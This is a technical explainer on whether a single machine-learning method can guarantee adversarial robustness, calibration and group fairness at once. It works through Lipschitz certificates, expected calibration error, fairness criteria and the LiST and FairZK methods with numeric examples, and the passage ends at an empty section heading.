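# Whether one machine-learning method can guarantee robustness, calibration and fairness

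## What the three guarantees say and what a single method would have to prove

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and people usually judge them by accuracy, the share of new inputs they label correctly. A classifier with 95% accuracy may still change its answer when someone alters an image's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, report 99% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, or approve far more applicants from one demographic group than from another. Researchers study these failures as problems of adversarial robustness, calibration and algorithmic fairness respectively, mostly in separate literatures with their own mathematics. Whether one method can rule out all three depends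 on what researchers in each field mean by a guarantee.

### Logits, margins and the certified radius

Most neural classifiers end by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and predict the label with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities, $\hat p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence. The margin is the correct label's logit minus the largest logit among the other labels, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

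How far an input can move before the prediction changes depends on how fast the logits move with it. Take a classifier whose input is a pair of numbers and whose two logits are $z = Wx$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(4,1)$ has logits 9 and 6. If the first label is correct, the margin is 3, and softmax gives a confidence of 95%. The matrix $W$ triples the length of $(1,1)$, sending it to $(3,3)$, and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. No vector grows more than threefold, so the largest singular value of $W$, also known as its spectral norm, is 3. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For a linear map, it equals the spectral norm. Deep networks alternate linear maps with simple nonlinear functions whose constants are known. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025)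 gives these as 1 for the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and 0.25 for the S-shaped sigmoid. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned the margin and the Lipschitz constant into a guarantee. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of logits by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the gap between two logits can shrink by at most $\sqrt2$ times that movement. No perturbation shorter than

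$$R(x) = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can therefore alter the predicted class. This is the certified radius. In the example it is $3/(3\sqrt2)\approx 0.71$. The example is simple enough to check against the truth: the two logits differ by $x_1-x_2$, they tie along the diagonal, and $(4,1)$ lies about 2.12 from it. The certificate is correct but three times too small, because the direction that $W$ stretches most, $(1,1)$, raises both logits equally and never changes the winner. In a deep network such slack can build up from layer to layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, call the product of layer constants overly pessimistic for ordinary trained networks, which is why researchers build special ones with a fixed constant in every layer.

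Written out, the property that the radius establishes is

$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The certificate is computed without the true label, which nobody knows when the model is in use. The computation instead uses the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the margin whenever the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate therefore proves only that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. To account for correctness, researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and certifies at radius $\varepsilon$.

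### Calibration

Calibration concerns the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p\quad\text{for all } p ,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Confidence varies continuously, so no finite sample can settle the matter at every $p$. The usual substitute sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE),

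$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other 40 in a bin where both are 0.6. The ECE is then $0.6\times0.1 + 0.4\times 0 = 0.06$.

The common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. In the matrix example, dividing by 3 turns the logits 9 and 6 into 3 and 2, and the confidence drops from 95% to 73%. The certified radius stays at 0.71 because the division shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, as *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains. Other divisors could give this prediction any confidence between 50% and 100% at the same radius, so a certificate for the label is compatible with almost any degree of miscalibration.

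### Fairness between groups

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group $a$ and 30 in group $b$ would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Here the positive label is repaying, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a) = P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b).$$

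The same criterion goes by other names, among them statistical parity and equal acceptance rate, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) records. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to it on two counts. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 applicants from one group and 30 from the other, and parity forbids that. Yet parity permits a lender to choose carefully in group $a$ and carelessly in group $b$, so long as the percentages match. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires equal true positive and false positive rates:

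$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=b),\quad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

The lender with perfect foresight passes this test.

Group calibration applies to a score $S$ rather than a decision. It requires

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s, G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and each group } g .$$

Among applicants with a score of 0.6, 60% should repay, whichever group they come from. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) explain why this property is desirable for risk scores in court. If the same score meant different risks for different groups, judges would have an incentive to take race into account when reading it. $S$ is the probability of the positive label, while the confidence in Guo and colleagues' definition is the probability of whichever label the network picks, so two papers that both report a "calibrated" model may have checked different probabilities.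 The choice of groups also varies. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) considers groups that divide the population without overlap, whereas multicalibration requires calibration on a large collection of subpopulations that may overlap.

### Three kinds of statement, three grades of evidence

Robustness is a claim about every point in a ball around one input, including points that will never occur in practice. Checking it requires the model's weights and that input, but no labels or data about other people. Calibration is a claim about an average, so a single prediction made with confidence 0.8 can be right or wrong but not calibrated. Group fairness compares the averages of two groups. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and true outcome, and not on the features or the form of the function.

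Robustness depends almost entirely on the shape of the function. The parity gap depends only on the decisions made about actual applicants, so two models that make the same decision about every applicant have identical gaps, even if one of them would change its decision over a one-dollar difference in reported income. Calibration and the parity gap also depend on the population. Under distribution shift, when a model is used on a different population from the one it was trained on, both can deteriorate while its weights, and the certified radius at any given input, stay the same.

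The three guarantees differ in the evidence available for them. For robustness, a strict proof is possible. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) contrast the deterministic certificates that come from Lipschitz constants with the probabilistic ones from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote among the resulting predictions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, provides neither kind of certificate. It yields a measured accuracy against the attacks tried so far, which a stronger attack can lower.

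For calibration and group fairness, the population is unknown, and a sample usually supports at best a bound that holds with a stated probability. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, derive an upper limit on a binary classifier's calibration error that holds with probability $1-\delta$. They have to assume something about how erratically the true frequency of positives varies with the score, because otherwise even unlimited data would not determine the error. The ECE, by contrast, is a measured value that changes with the choice of bins. For fairness, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) extends a standard family of statistical bounds to demographic parity and equalized odds. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a high-probability bound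 on parity violations regardless of the starting model's quality.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a proof from the weights alone. They bound the parity gap using spectral norms, but also need population statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average features. They remark that fairness cannot hold for every possible input unless the model is trivial.

### Words that change meaning

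Claims to have unified these aims often rest on a different sense of "robust" or "fair". The kinds of robustness in the following three papers, for example, all differ from a certified radius. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) describes robustness broadly, as maintaining performance under a variety of conditions, including distribution shift as well as input tampering. In *Fairis* (2026), which deals with models that several parties train together, the adversary is a participant who corrupts the training. *FAST-CAD* (2025), on stroke diagnosis, claims a unified framework with theoretical guarantees, and its "robust optimization" minimizes the risk of the worst-off group.

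The meaning of "fair" also varies. The "fairness guarantees" in *GF-Score* (2026) concern label classes, such as cat and truck. Rivas and Frank (2026) point out in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that researchers working on image classifiers often mean this kind of fairness. A model can achieve it without anyone having examined demographic groups.

A further sense comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*: similar individuals should receive similar treatment. If $M(x)$ is the distribution over outcomes that person $x$ faces, they require

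$$D\bigl(M(x),M(y)\bigr)\le d(x,y)$$

for every pair of people, where $D$ measures the difference between distributions and $d$ how unlike the two people are for the task at hand. This is a Lipschitz condition, and its resemblance to robustness is real. But the distance $d$ is a social judgement, which Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or a civil rights organization supplying, and the Euclidean distance between two images or two application forms is no substitute for it. Nor does the condition by itself equalize any rate between groups.

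### The constant predictor

None of the definitions so far requires a classifier to be useful. Suppose the lender gives all 200 applicants the same score, the overall base rate of 0.45, and approves only those who score above 0.5. The lender then makes no loans, and the score doesn't distinguish one applicant from another. Yet no perturbation changes a constant output, so the certified radius is unlimited. The approval rate is zero in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, and the true and false positive rates are also zero in both, which satisfies equalized odds. Of the 200 applicants, 90 would repay, or 45%, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero.

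This predictor fails only the group calibration test. Its score is 15 points too low for group $a$ and 15 points too high for group $b$, and the two errors cancel in the overall average. If the base rates were equal, it would pass every test. Giving each group its own base rate as a score fixes the failure, and Pleiss and colleagues show that this is the only constant score that is calibrated for that group. But the lender then approves everyone in group $a$ and no one in group $b$, which violates parity and equalized odds as badly as possible, and still cannot rank two applicants from the same group.

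The fairness papers addressed this early. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant predictor satisfies equalized odds, so they minimize a loss subject to that criterion. Dwork and colleagues do the same, since mapping everybody to the same distribution always satisfies their condition. Certified robust accuracy is partly protected because it counts only correct predictions, but the constant lender would still score 55% at every radius. Any joint claim must therefore include accuracy. A complete one would also state the share of inputs certified at a given radius, limits on the calibration error within each group and on a named gap between groups, and the probability that those limits hold for the population in question.

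### Three senses of "single method"

A method might count as a single method because it controls one quantity. Chiron and colleagues adjust a network's Lipschitz constant during training until its confidence needs no temperature correction. Adjusting this constant provides both robustness and calibration, although they prove only the robustness and measure the calibration. Their method does not address fairness between groups.

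A single method might instead be one training procedure. Rivas and Frank train on adversarial inputs while keeping the squared difference between two groups' average scores within a fixed limit. They don't certify robustness. They also don't formally bound demographic parity, because the limit applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

The most demanding sense is one certificate, a single inequality that covers several properties. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, took a step towards it with worst-case bounds on calibration when an attacker perturbs the inputs. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin $k$, under any perturbation of length up to $R$, by a sum:

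$$\widehat{\text{Cal}}_k + \epsilon_k + L_k R .$$

The first term is the gap measured on clean data, the second is a statistical allowance for sampling error, and the third is the most that confidence can drift. These terms rest on different grades of evidence, and the sum is only as reliable as the least reliable of them. Here that is arguably $L_k$, because the method approximates the Lipschitz constant by the gradient at each data point, and the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the ball. In tests on medical images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins when the test data resembled the data used to compute the bound. On shifted data, with one of the networks and the stronger attacks, it held for 23%.

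Each of these methods joins two of the aims, and researchers disagree about how to reach the third. Some argue that bounding a matrix quantity, usually the spectral norm, can serve all three, because each failure involves a model responding too sharply to some difference between inputs. Advocates of multicalibration expect fairness and resilience to distribution shift to follow from calibration on enough subpopulations. Others hold that the aims conflict and that someone has to choose between them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a recent proof that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of parity, equal error rates and group calibration. Still others would prove each property with the tool that suits it and then combine the proofs. They might use a Lipschitz certificate for robustness and conformal prediction (which outputs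 a set of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability) for uncertainty.

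## The case for one bound on how sharply a network responds to its input

The simplest candidate for a single method is to control one number, the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. A network responds too sharply to small differences between inputs if it changes its label when a few pixels shift, if its confidence jumps from 60% to 95% between two nearly identical scans, or if it scores two groups of loan applicants far apart although their finances are similar. A low $L$ rules out all three, and anyone who has the weights can compute an upper bound on $L$ without data.

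### From spectral norms to a certified radius

Suppose two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, pass through a network layer by layer. The first layer multiplies both by a weight matrix $W_1$ and adds the same constant vector to each. The constants cancel in the difference, which becomes $W_1(x-x')$ and is at most $\|W_1\|$ times as long as $x-x'$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the spectral norm. A ReLU can't enlarge it. The second layer stretches the remaining difference by at most $\|W_2\|$, and so on. After $K$ layers,

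$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;\|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\;\|x-x'\| .$$

This is why multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on $L$. For example, a network with three layers whose spectral norms are 2, 1.5 and 1 has $L\le 3$.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give rules for networks that are not simple chains. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the branches' constants add up too. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no finite constant that holds for all inputs. Attention multiplies the input by functions of that same input, so its slope grows with the size of the input. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that are Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. So in practice, the case for $L$ mostly concerns image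 classifiers and small models for tabular data.

The certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. The $\sqrt2$ comes from the lead of the correct label $y$ over a rival $j$ (that is, $z_y-z_j$), which is the inner product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance the logits move.

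The $\sqrt2$ is specific to Euclidean distance. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general $p$-norms. In Brau and colleagues' version, the factor becomes $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, which corresponds to $p=\infty$, the factor is 2.

For one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product of the layer constants was about 40 times the network's true constant. To avoid such a loose bound, researchers fix each layer's constant in advance, using techniques that Brau and colleagues sort into three groups. The first adds a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, but the trained matrices are only close to orthogonal. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters,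 using a formula that keeps its singular values at or below 1. The third changes the optimizer so that every update keeps the weight matrices orthogonal.

Hu and colleagues took the third route. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their largest network trained without extra data classified 85.0% of test images correctly and reached a certified robust accuracy of 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). A larger version trained with additional synthetic images reached 92.7% and 81.7%. On the much harder ImageNet, the two figures were 57.0% and 41.2%.

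These certificates are theorems about $L$, but software can miscompute $L$. Spectral norms are usually computed by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that a team that formally verified a certifier found similar flaws in the reference code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, a model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, yet attacks within the certified distance succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58% of images. Methods that approach the spectral norm from above avoid the power-iteration error.

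### The same constant applied to confidence and to groups

A hypothetical lender's network illustrates what else follows from $L$. The network has a single logit $f(x)$ with $L=3$, and it recommends a loan when the logit is positive. One applicant's logit is 0.6. The recommendation can change only if the logit reaches zero, and since there is no second logit to move the other way, the $\sqrt2$ drops out. The certified radius is

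$$\frac{|f(x)|}{L}=\frac{0.6}{3}=0.2 .$$

The network applies the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn the logit into a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so the score's is at most $L/4=0.75$. This applicant's score is 0.646, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can change it by at most 0.075. That limit is nearly exact here, because a perturbation of this size could lower the logit to 0.3, which would lower the score by 0.071.

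The bound on the difference between two groups' mean scores depends on the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the least average distance that one group's data would have to move to match the other's. Suppose this distance is 0.4 for two groups of applicants. Members of one group can then be paired with members of the other so that the pairs are 0.4 apart on average. The scores within each pair differ by at most 0.75 times the distance between its members, so the groups' mean scores differ by at most $0.75\times0.4=0.3$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in means that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce, so no smaller multiple of the distance would be a valid bound for all such functions.

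The same argument applies to distribution shift. If next year's applicants are at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from this year's, the mean score changes by at most 0.075, whatever form the shift takes. The proposal's main attraction is that one number, computed once from the weights, limits the effect of an attacker, a change in the population and a difference between groups.

But a limit on how far confidence can drift doesn't show that the confidence was right. Suppose only 40% of applicants who score about 0.65 repay. A small change to an application then moves the score by at most 0.075, but the score was already about 0.25 too high. A constant predictor has $L=0$, so its score never changes, whether or not it is accurate. Group calibration can even set a minimum for $L$, because when two similar groups have different base rates, scores that match those rates have to change quickly between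 the groups.

The three bounds also respond differently to temperature scaling. If all the logits are divided by 2, the applicant's logit becomes 0.3 and $L$ becomes 1.5. The limits on confidence drift and on the difference in mean scores depend on $L$ itself, so the first falls from 0.075 to 0.0375 and the second from 0.3 to 0.15. The certified radius stays at 0.2 because it depends on the ratio of the margin to $L$, and both are halved. Rescaling can therefore make $L$ arbitrarily small without making any label harder to change. To gain robustness, one has to limit $L$ during training, when the network can still learn a different function.

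### Why training without a limit leads to overconfidence

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, defend limiting how sharply a network responds to its input against the common view that this makes networks less accurate. They first argue that every ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, even if nobody knows it, and that dividing its logits by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 that predicts the same label for every input. Limiting the constant therefore restricts how steep the function is, but not the shape of the boundary between classes. To demonstrate this, they gave the images in CIFAR-100 random labels, which a network can only memorize, and trained a network with constant 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

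They also identify an ideal classifier for the two-class case, the function that returns each input's distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius is tight, meaning that it equals the true distance to the nearest successful attack. If the boundary makes the fewest possible errors, no classifier with the same error rate has better certificates. Nobody can construct this function directly because the best boundary is unknown, but its existence shows that tight certificates and maximum accuracy are compatible in principle.

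Their second argument is about cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Take two training points, $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels, and the one-parameter model $f(x)=wx$. Any positive $w$ classifies both correctly, but the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, from 0.31 at $w=1$ to 0.13 at $w=2$ and 0.00005 at $w=10$. The loss has no minimum, so an optimizer with unlimited time would increase $w$ forever, and the confidence would approach 100%. Béthune and colleagues prove more generally that if training drives the cross-entropy of an unconstrained network to zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit and its probabilities on the training data converge to 0 or 1, which carry no information about the network's real reliability. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the spectral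 norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

This explains overconfidence well, but fragility less directly. In the two-point example, the logit and the Lipschitz constant both grow in proportion to $w$, so the distance from each point to the boundary stays at 1 however confident the model becomes. A network becomes fragile when its slope grows faster than its margins. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. Limiting $L$ addresses both problems, but in different ways, and the value of $L$ that suits one may not suit the other.

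Béthune and colleagues find a similar conflict between robustness and accuracy. When the constant is fixed, the temperature in the loss determines whether training favours robustness or accuracy. At one extreme, the network maximizes its average certificate, with errors counted as negative. The resulting classifier may be wrong on almost half of all inputs, even when the two classes don't overlap. At the other extreme, it behaves like an unconstrained network. With a well-chosen temperature, a small network with constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

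### LiST: using calibration to choose the constant

If $L$ affects accuracy, robustness and confidence, researchers need a way to choose it. They usually fix it at 1 and search for a good temperature in the loss. LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), the method of Chiron and colleagues, instead uses calibration to choose $L$. It starts from the observation that dividing a trained network's logits by $T$ also divides its Lipschitz constant by $T$. If temperature scaling would correct a network's confidence with $T=1.25$, the network's constant is 25% too high for good calibration.

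The two operations differ once training is involved. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at different constants had their lowest calibration error near $L=32$. If rescaling were a full substitute for training, a network trained at $L=1$ would need its logits multiplied by about 32. The best multiplier was 1.85. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to accuracy: the network with $L=1$ is right far less often, so the confidence that matches its performance is lower. For this reason one can't train a single network, read off its ideal temperature and compute the right constant. LiST searches for it instead:

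1. Set aside 10% of the training images and start from some constant, such as $L=1$.
2. Train for one epoch (one pass through the remaining images) under the current constant. The method gives each of the network's 18 weight layers the constant $L^{1/18}$, so that their product is $L$.
3. Fit the temperature $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on the images set aside.
4. Replace $L$ with $L/T$. An overconfident network has $T>1$, and its limit becomes tighter. An underconfident network has $T<1$, and its limit becomes looser.
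5. Repeat until $L$ varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
6. Freeze $L$, return the images set aside to the training data and train for another 100 epochs.

At the start the network is untrained and its confidence is low, so $L$ rises quickly. As it learns, it becomes overconfident and $L$ comes down again. The search on CIFAR-10 took about 2,200 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary baseline network. Starting values of $L$ from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

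The user can also set an offset, which the method subtracts from the logit of the correct label during training. This forces the network to raise that logit above the others by a larger margin. The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages averaged over three runs. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard suite of attack algorithms, with perturbations of length up to 0.5, and the certificates are for a radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack because the attack can use much larger perturbations than the certificates cover.

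| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $L=1$ | 63.14 | 23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Fixed $L=4$ | 78.17 | 13.46 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Fixed $L=16$ | 85.49 | 3.21 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| Fixed $L=32$ | 86.73 | 1.60 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| Fixed $L=128$ | 88.55 | 5.51 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

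LiST has the lowest calibration error in the table at either offset. The ordinary network was more accurate, at 92.95%, but its expected calibration error was 4.72% and its accuracy fell to 0.28% under attack. Adversarially trained networks resisted the attack better than LiST but were worse calibrated. These results support the claim that one control can serve several aims.

The rows with a fixed constant also show the limits of that claim. Accuracy rises with $L$, calibration is best around 32, and certified robust accuracy is best at 4, where the network understates its confidence by 13 points. A lower constant isn't always more robust, since at $L=1$ the margins have shrunk along with the slope. Without an offset, LiST settles where calibration is good but loses almost half of the certified accuracy available at $L=4$. The offset of 3 recovers that certified accuracy but lowers ordinary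 accuracy by about ten points. A user who wants both calibration and robustness therefore has to adjust two controls.

It is also unclear how much LiST improves on the simpler procedure of training with a fixed constant and then applying temperature scaling. Chiron and colleagues compared all the networks without temperature scaling to see how well calibrated training alone had made them. But the network with $L=4$ errs almost entirely in one direction, and temperature scaling corrects that kind of error without changing the network's accuracy of 78.17% or its certified accuracy of 62.12%. The result would probably resemble LiST with an offset of 3. LiST's remaining advantages would be that it needs no search over constants and can use all the data for the final training.

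On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, LiST without an offset reached 57.33% accuracy and 10.39% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues' much larger network had almost the same accuracy, 57.4%, but reached 44.1% certified accuracy at the same radius. They did not report its calibration.

Chiron and colleagues have only measurements for calibration itself, but they prove that a constant $L^*$ exists at which the ideal temperature $T$ is exactly 1. The proof assumes that $T$ is below 1 for some small constant $L$ and above 1 for some large one, and that the trained network's logits change continuously with $L$, so $T$ must equal 1 somewhere in between. Continuity might not hold, because a slightly different $L$ could lead the optimizer to a quite different solution. They leave open whether $L^*$ is unique. Its value depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the data, and it fell from 34.66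 to 5.20 with only 1,000 training images.

More importantly, $T=1$ is a weaker condition than calibration. Setting the derivative of the cross-entropy to zero shows that it amounts to a single equation,

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\sum_i\sum_k \hat p_{i,k}\,z_{i,k},$$

where $i$ runs over the images set aside, $y_i$ is the correct label and $k$ runs over all labels. The correct labels' logits must add up to the total that the network's own probabilities predict. Calibration requires a separate equality at every level of confidence, and group calibration requires one at every level for each group. A network can satisfy the single equation while it is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another, much as the lender's constant score in the earlier example was right overall and wrong for both groups.

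The paper's figures also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The main comparison gives LiST without an offset an ECE of 0.79% and a certified accuracy of 34.52%. The ablation study, which varies one ingredient at a time, lists the same setting with all 50,000 training images at 1.27% and 25.78%. The standard deviation of the certified accuracy across runs was 1.76 points, so a difference of almost nine is unlikely to be due to chance. The lower accuracy fits the results for fixed constants better, because LiST reportedly settled at a constant of 34.66 and the network fixed at 32 already certified only 30.83%. An ECE of 1.27% would still beat every fixed constant in the table, but the lead over $L=32$ would shrink from 0.81 points to 0.33.

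### FairZK: bounding the difference between groups from the weights

The closest attempt to control fairness between groups in the same way is FairZK, which Zhang and colleagues designed for a company that wants to prove its model is fair without revealing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can do this by convincing outsiders that a computation on secret numbers gave a certain result, while disclosing nothing else about those numbers. Proving thousands of individual predictions takes a long time, and fairness proved on one dataset might not hold on the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a bound that needs only the weights and some summary statistics about the population.

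They use two statistics for each feature, such as income or age. One is the difference between the two groups' means, and the other is the furthest that any person lies from the mean of their own group. Writing these as vectors $\delta$ and $\Delta$, they show that for logistic regression, where the score is $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, the groups' mean scores differ by at most

$$\tfrac14\,|w\cdot\delta| \;+\; \tfrac12\,|w|\cdot\Delta ,$$

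where $|w|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is easy to understand. The groups' mean logits differ by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, and the sigmoid shrinks any difference to a quarter or less. The second term is there because the sigmoid is curved, so that a group's mean score isn't the score of its average member. An individual's logit can lie up to $|w|\cdot\Delta$ from the group's mean logit. This can shift the group's mean score by up to a quarter of that amount, and the shift can happen in both groups.

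The second term is usually the larger one. Suppose there is one feature with weight 3, the group means differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's mean. FairZK's bound is then $0.075+0.75=0.825$. If the second group is a copy of the first shifted by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 and the earlier argument gives a bound of 0.075, one eleventh of FairZK's. Even if the two groups were identical, FairZK's bound would be 0.75. However, FairZK's bound requires only means and ranges, which a census bureau might publish, whereas the Wasserstein distance requires the full distribution of both groups.

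For a network with several layers, Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each layer in turn. If $a$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and $W_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$, then

$$\|\delta_\ell\|\le a\,\|W_\ell\|\,\|\delta_{\ell-1}\|+2a\,\|\Delta_\ell\|,\qquad \Delta_\ell\le a\,|W_\ell|\,\Delta_{\ell-1},$$

except that the factor $a$ is missing from the second inequality in the first layer. The spectral norm limits how much each layer can amplify the difference between the group means. The spread within groups passes through $|W_\ell|$, the matrix of absolute values, so positive and negative weights that would cancel in the real network add up in the bound. FairZK therefore relies on a second matrix quantity besides the spectral norm, and it is this one that inflates the result.

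Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on three datasets common in fairness research: Adult (income by gender), German (credit by gender) and Compas (reoffending by ethnicity). For each dataset they trained three logistic regressions and three networks of two or three layers, with different degrees of fairness. Each cell gives the measured parity gap, then the bound.

| Data and model | Least fair | Middle | Fairest |
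|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 0.192; 10.32 | 0.074; 8.87 | 0.048; 1.17 |
| Adult, network | 0.138; 98.37 | 0.095; 56.99 | 0.007; 54.79 |
| German, logistic | 0.102; 11.74 | 0.066; 10.56 | 0.021; 8.80 |
| German, network | 0.087; 2021.59 | 0.049; 1590.23 | 0.014; 301.22 |
| Compas, logistic | 0.232; 8.08 | 0.153; 2.25 | 0.019; 1.18 |
| Compas, network | 0.249; 172.99 | 0.161; 65.43 | 0.000; 9.95 |

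Every bound in the table exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between two rates, so none of them guarantees anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, call tight bounds an open problem, and propose using the number as a "fairness score" instead. The score has some merit, since within each row it falls whenever the measured gap falls. However, the size of the drop in the score is not a reliable guide to the size of the drop in the gap. Between the second and third Adult networks, the gap shrank by a factor of almost 14 and the score by 4%. Scores from different rows aren't comparable. The fairest Adult network has a score five times that of the least fair Adult regression, although its gap is 27 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest publishing reference scores for each architecture, or adjusting for the number and size of the layers.

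The agreement within rows is also partly a result of how the models were made fairer, because limiting the spectral norms and masking the features on which the groups differ most both directly shrink terms of the bound. Models made fair by another method would be a harder test. The lowest scores for Compas belong to models with accuracies of 52% and 53%, barely better than a coin toss, so some of their fairness may come from no longer distinguishing between people.

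The bound covers only models with a yes-or-no output and fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. Zhang and colleagues expect it to extend to other architectures. They also say it extends to equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns true positive rates, if one computes the statistics separately for people with a positive true label.

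Their cryptography may be more useful for a joint guarantee than the fairness bound. To prove a spectral norm, the company supplies all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $WW^\top$ in encrypted form and proves that they satisfy the defining equations up to a small rounding error. It also proves that the eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, so it can't leave out the largest eigenvalue. This rules out the underestimates that power iteration can produce. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds on a laptop. Multiplying the proved norms gives an upper bound on $L$, so an outsider could, in principle, certify the robustness of a model whose weights remain secret.

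### Why similar mean scores don't imply similar decisions

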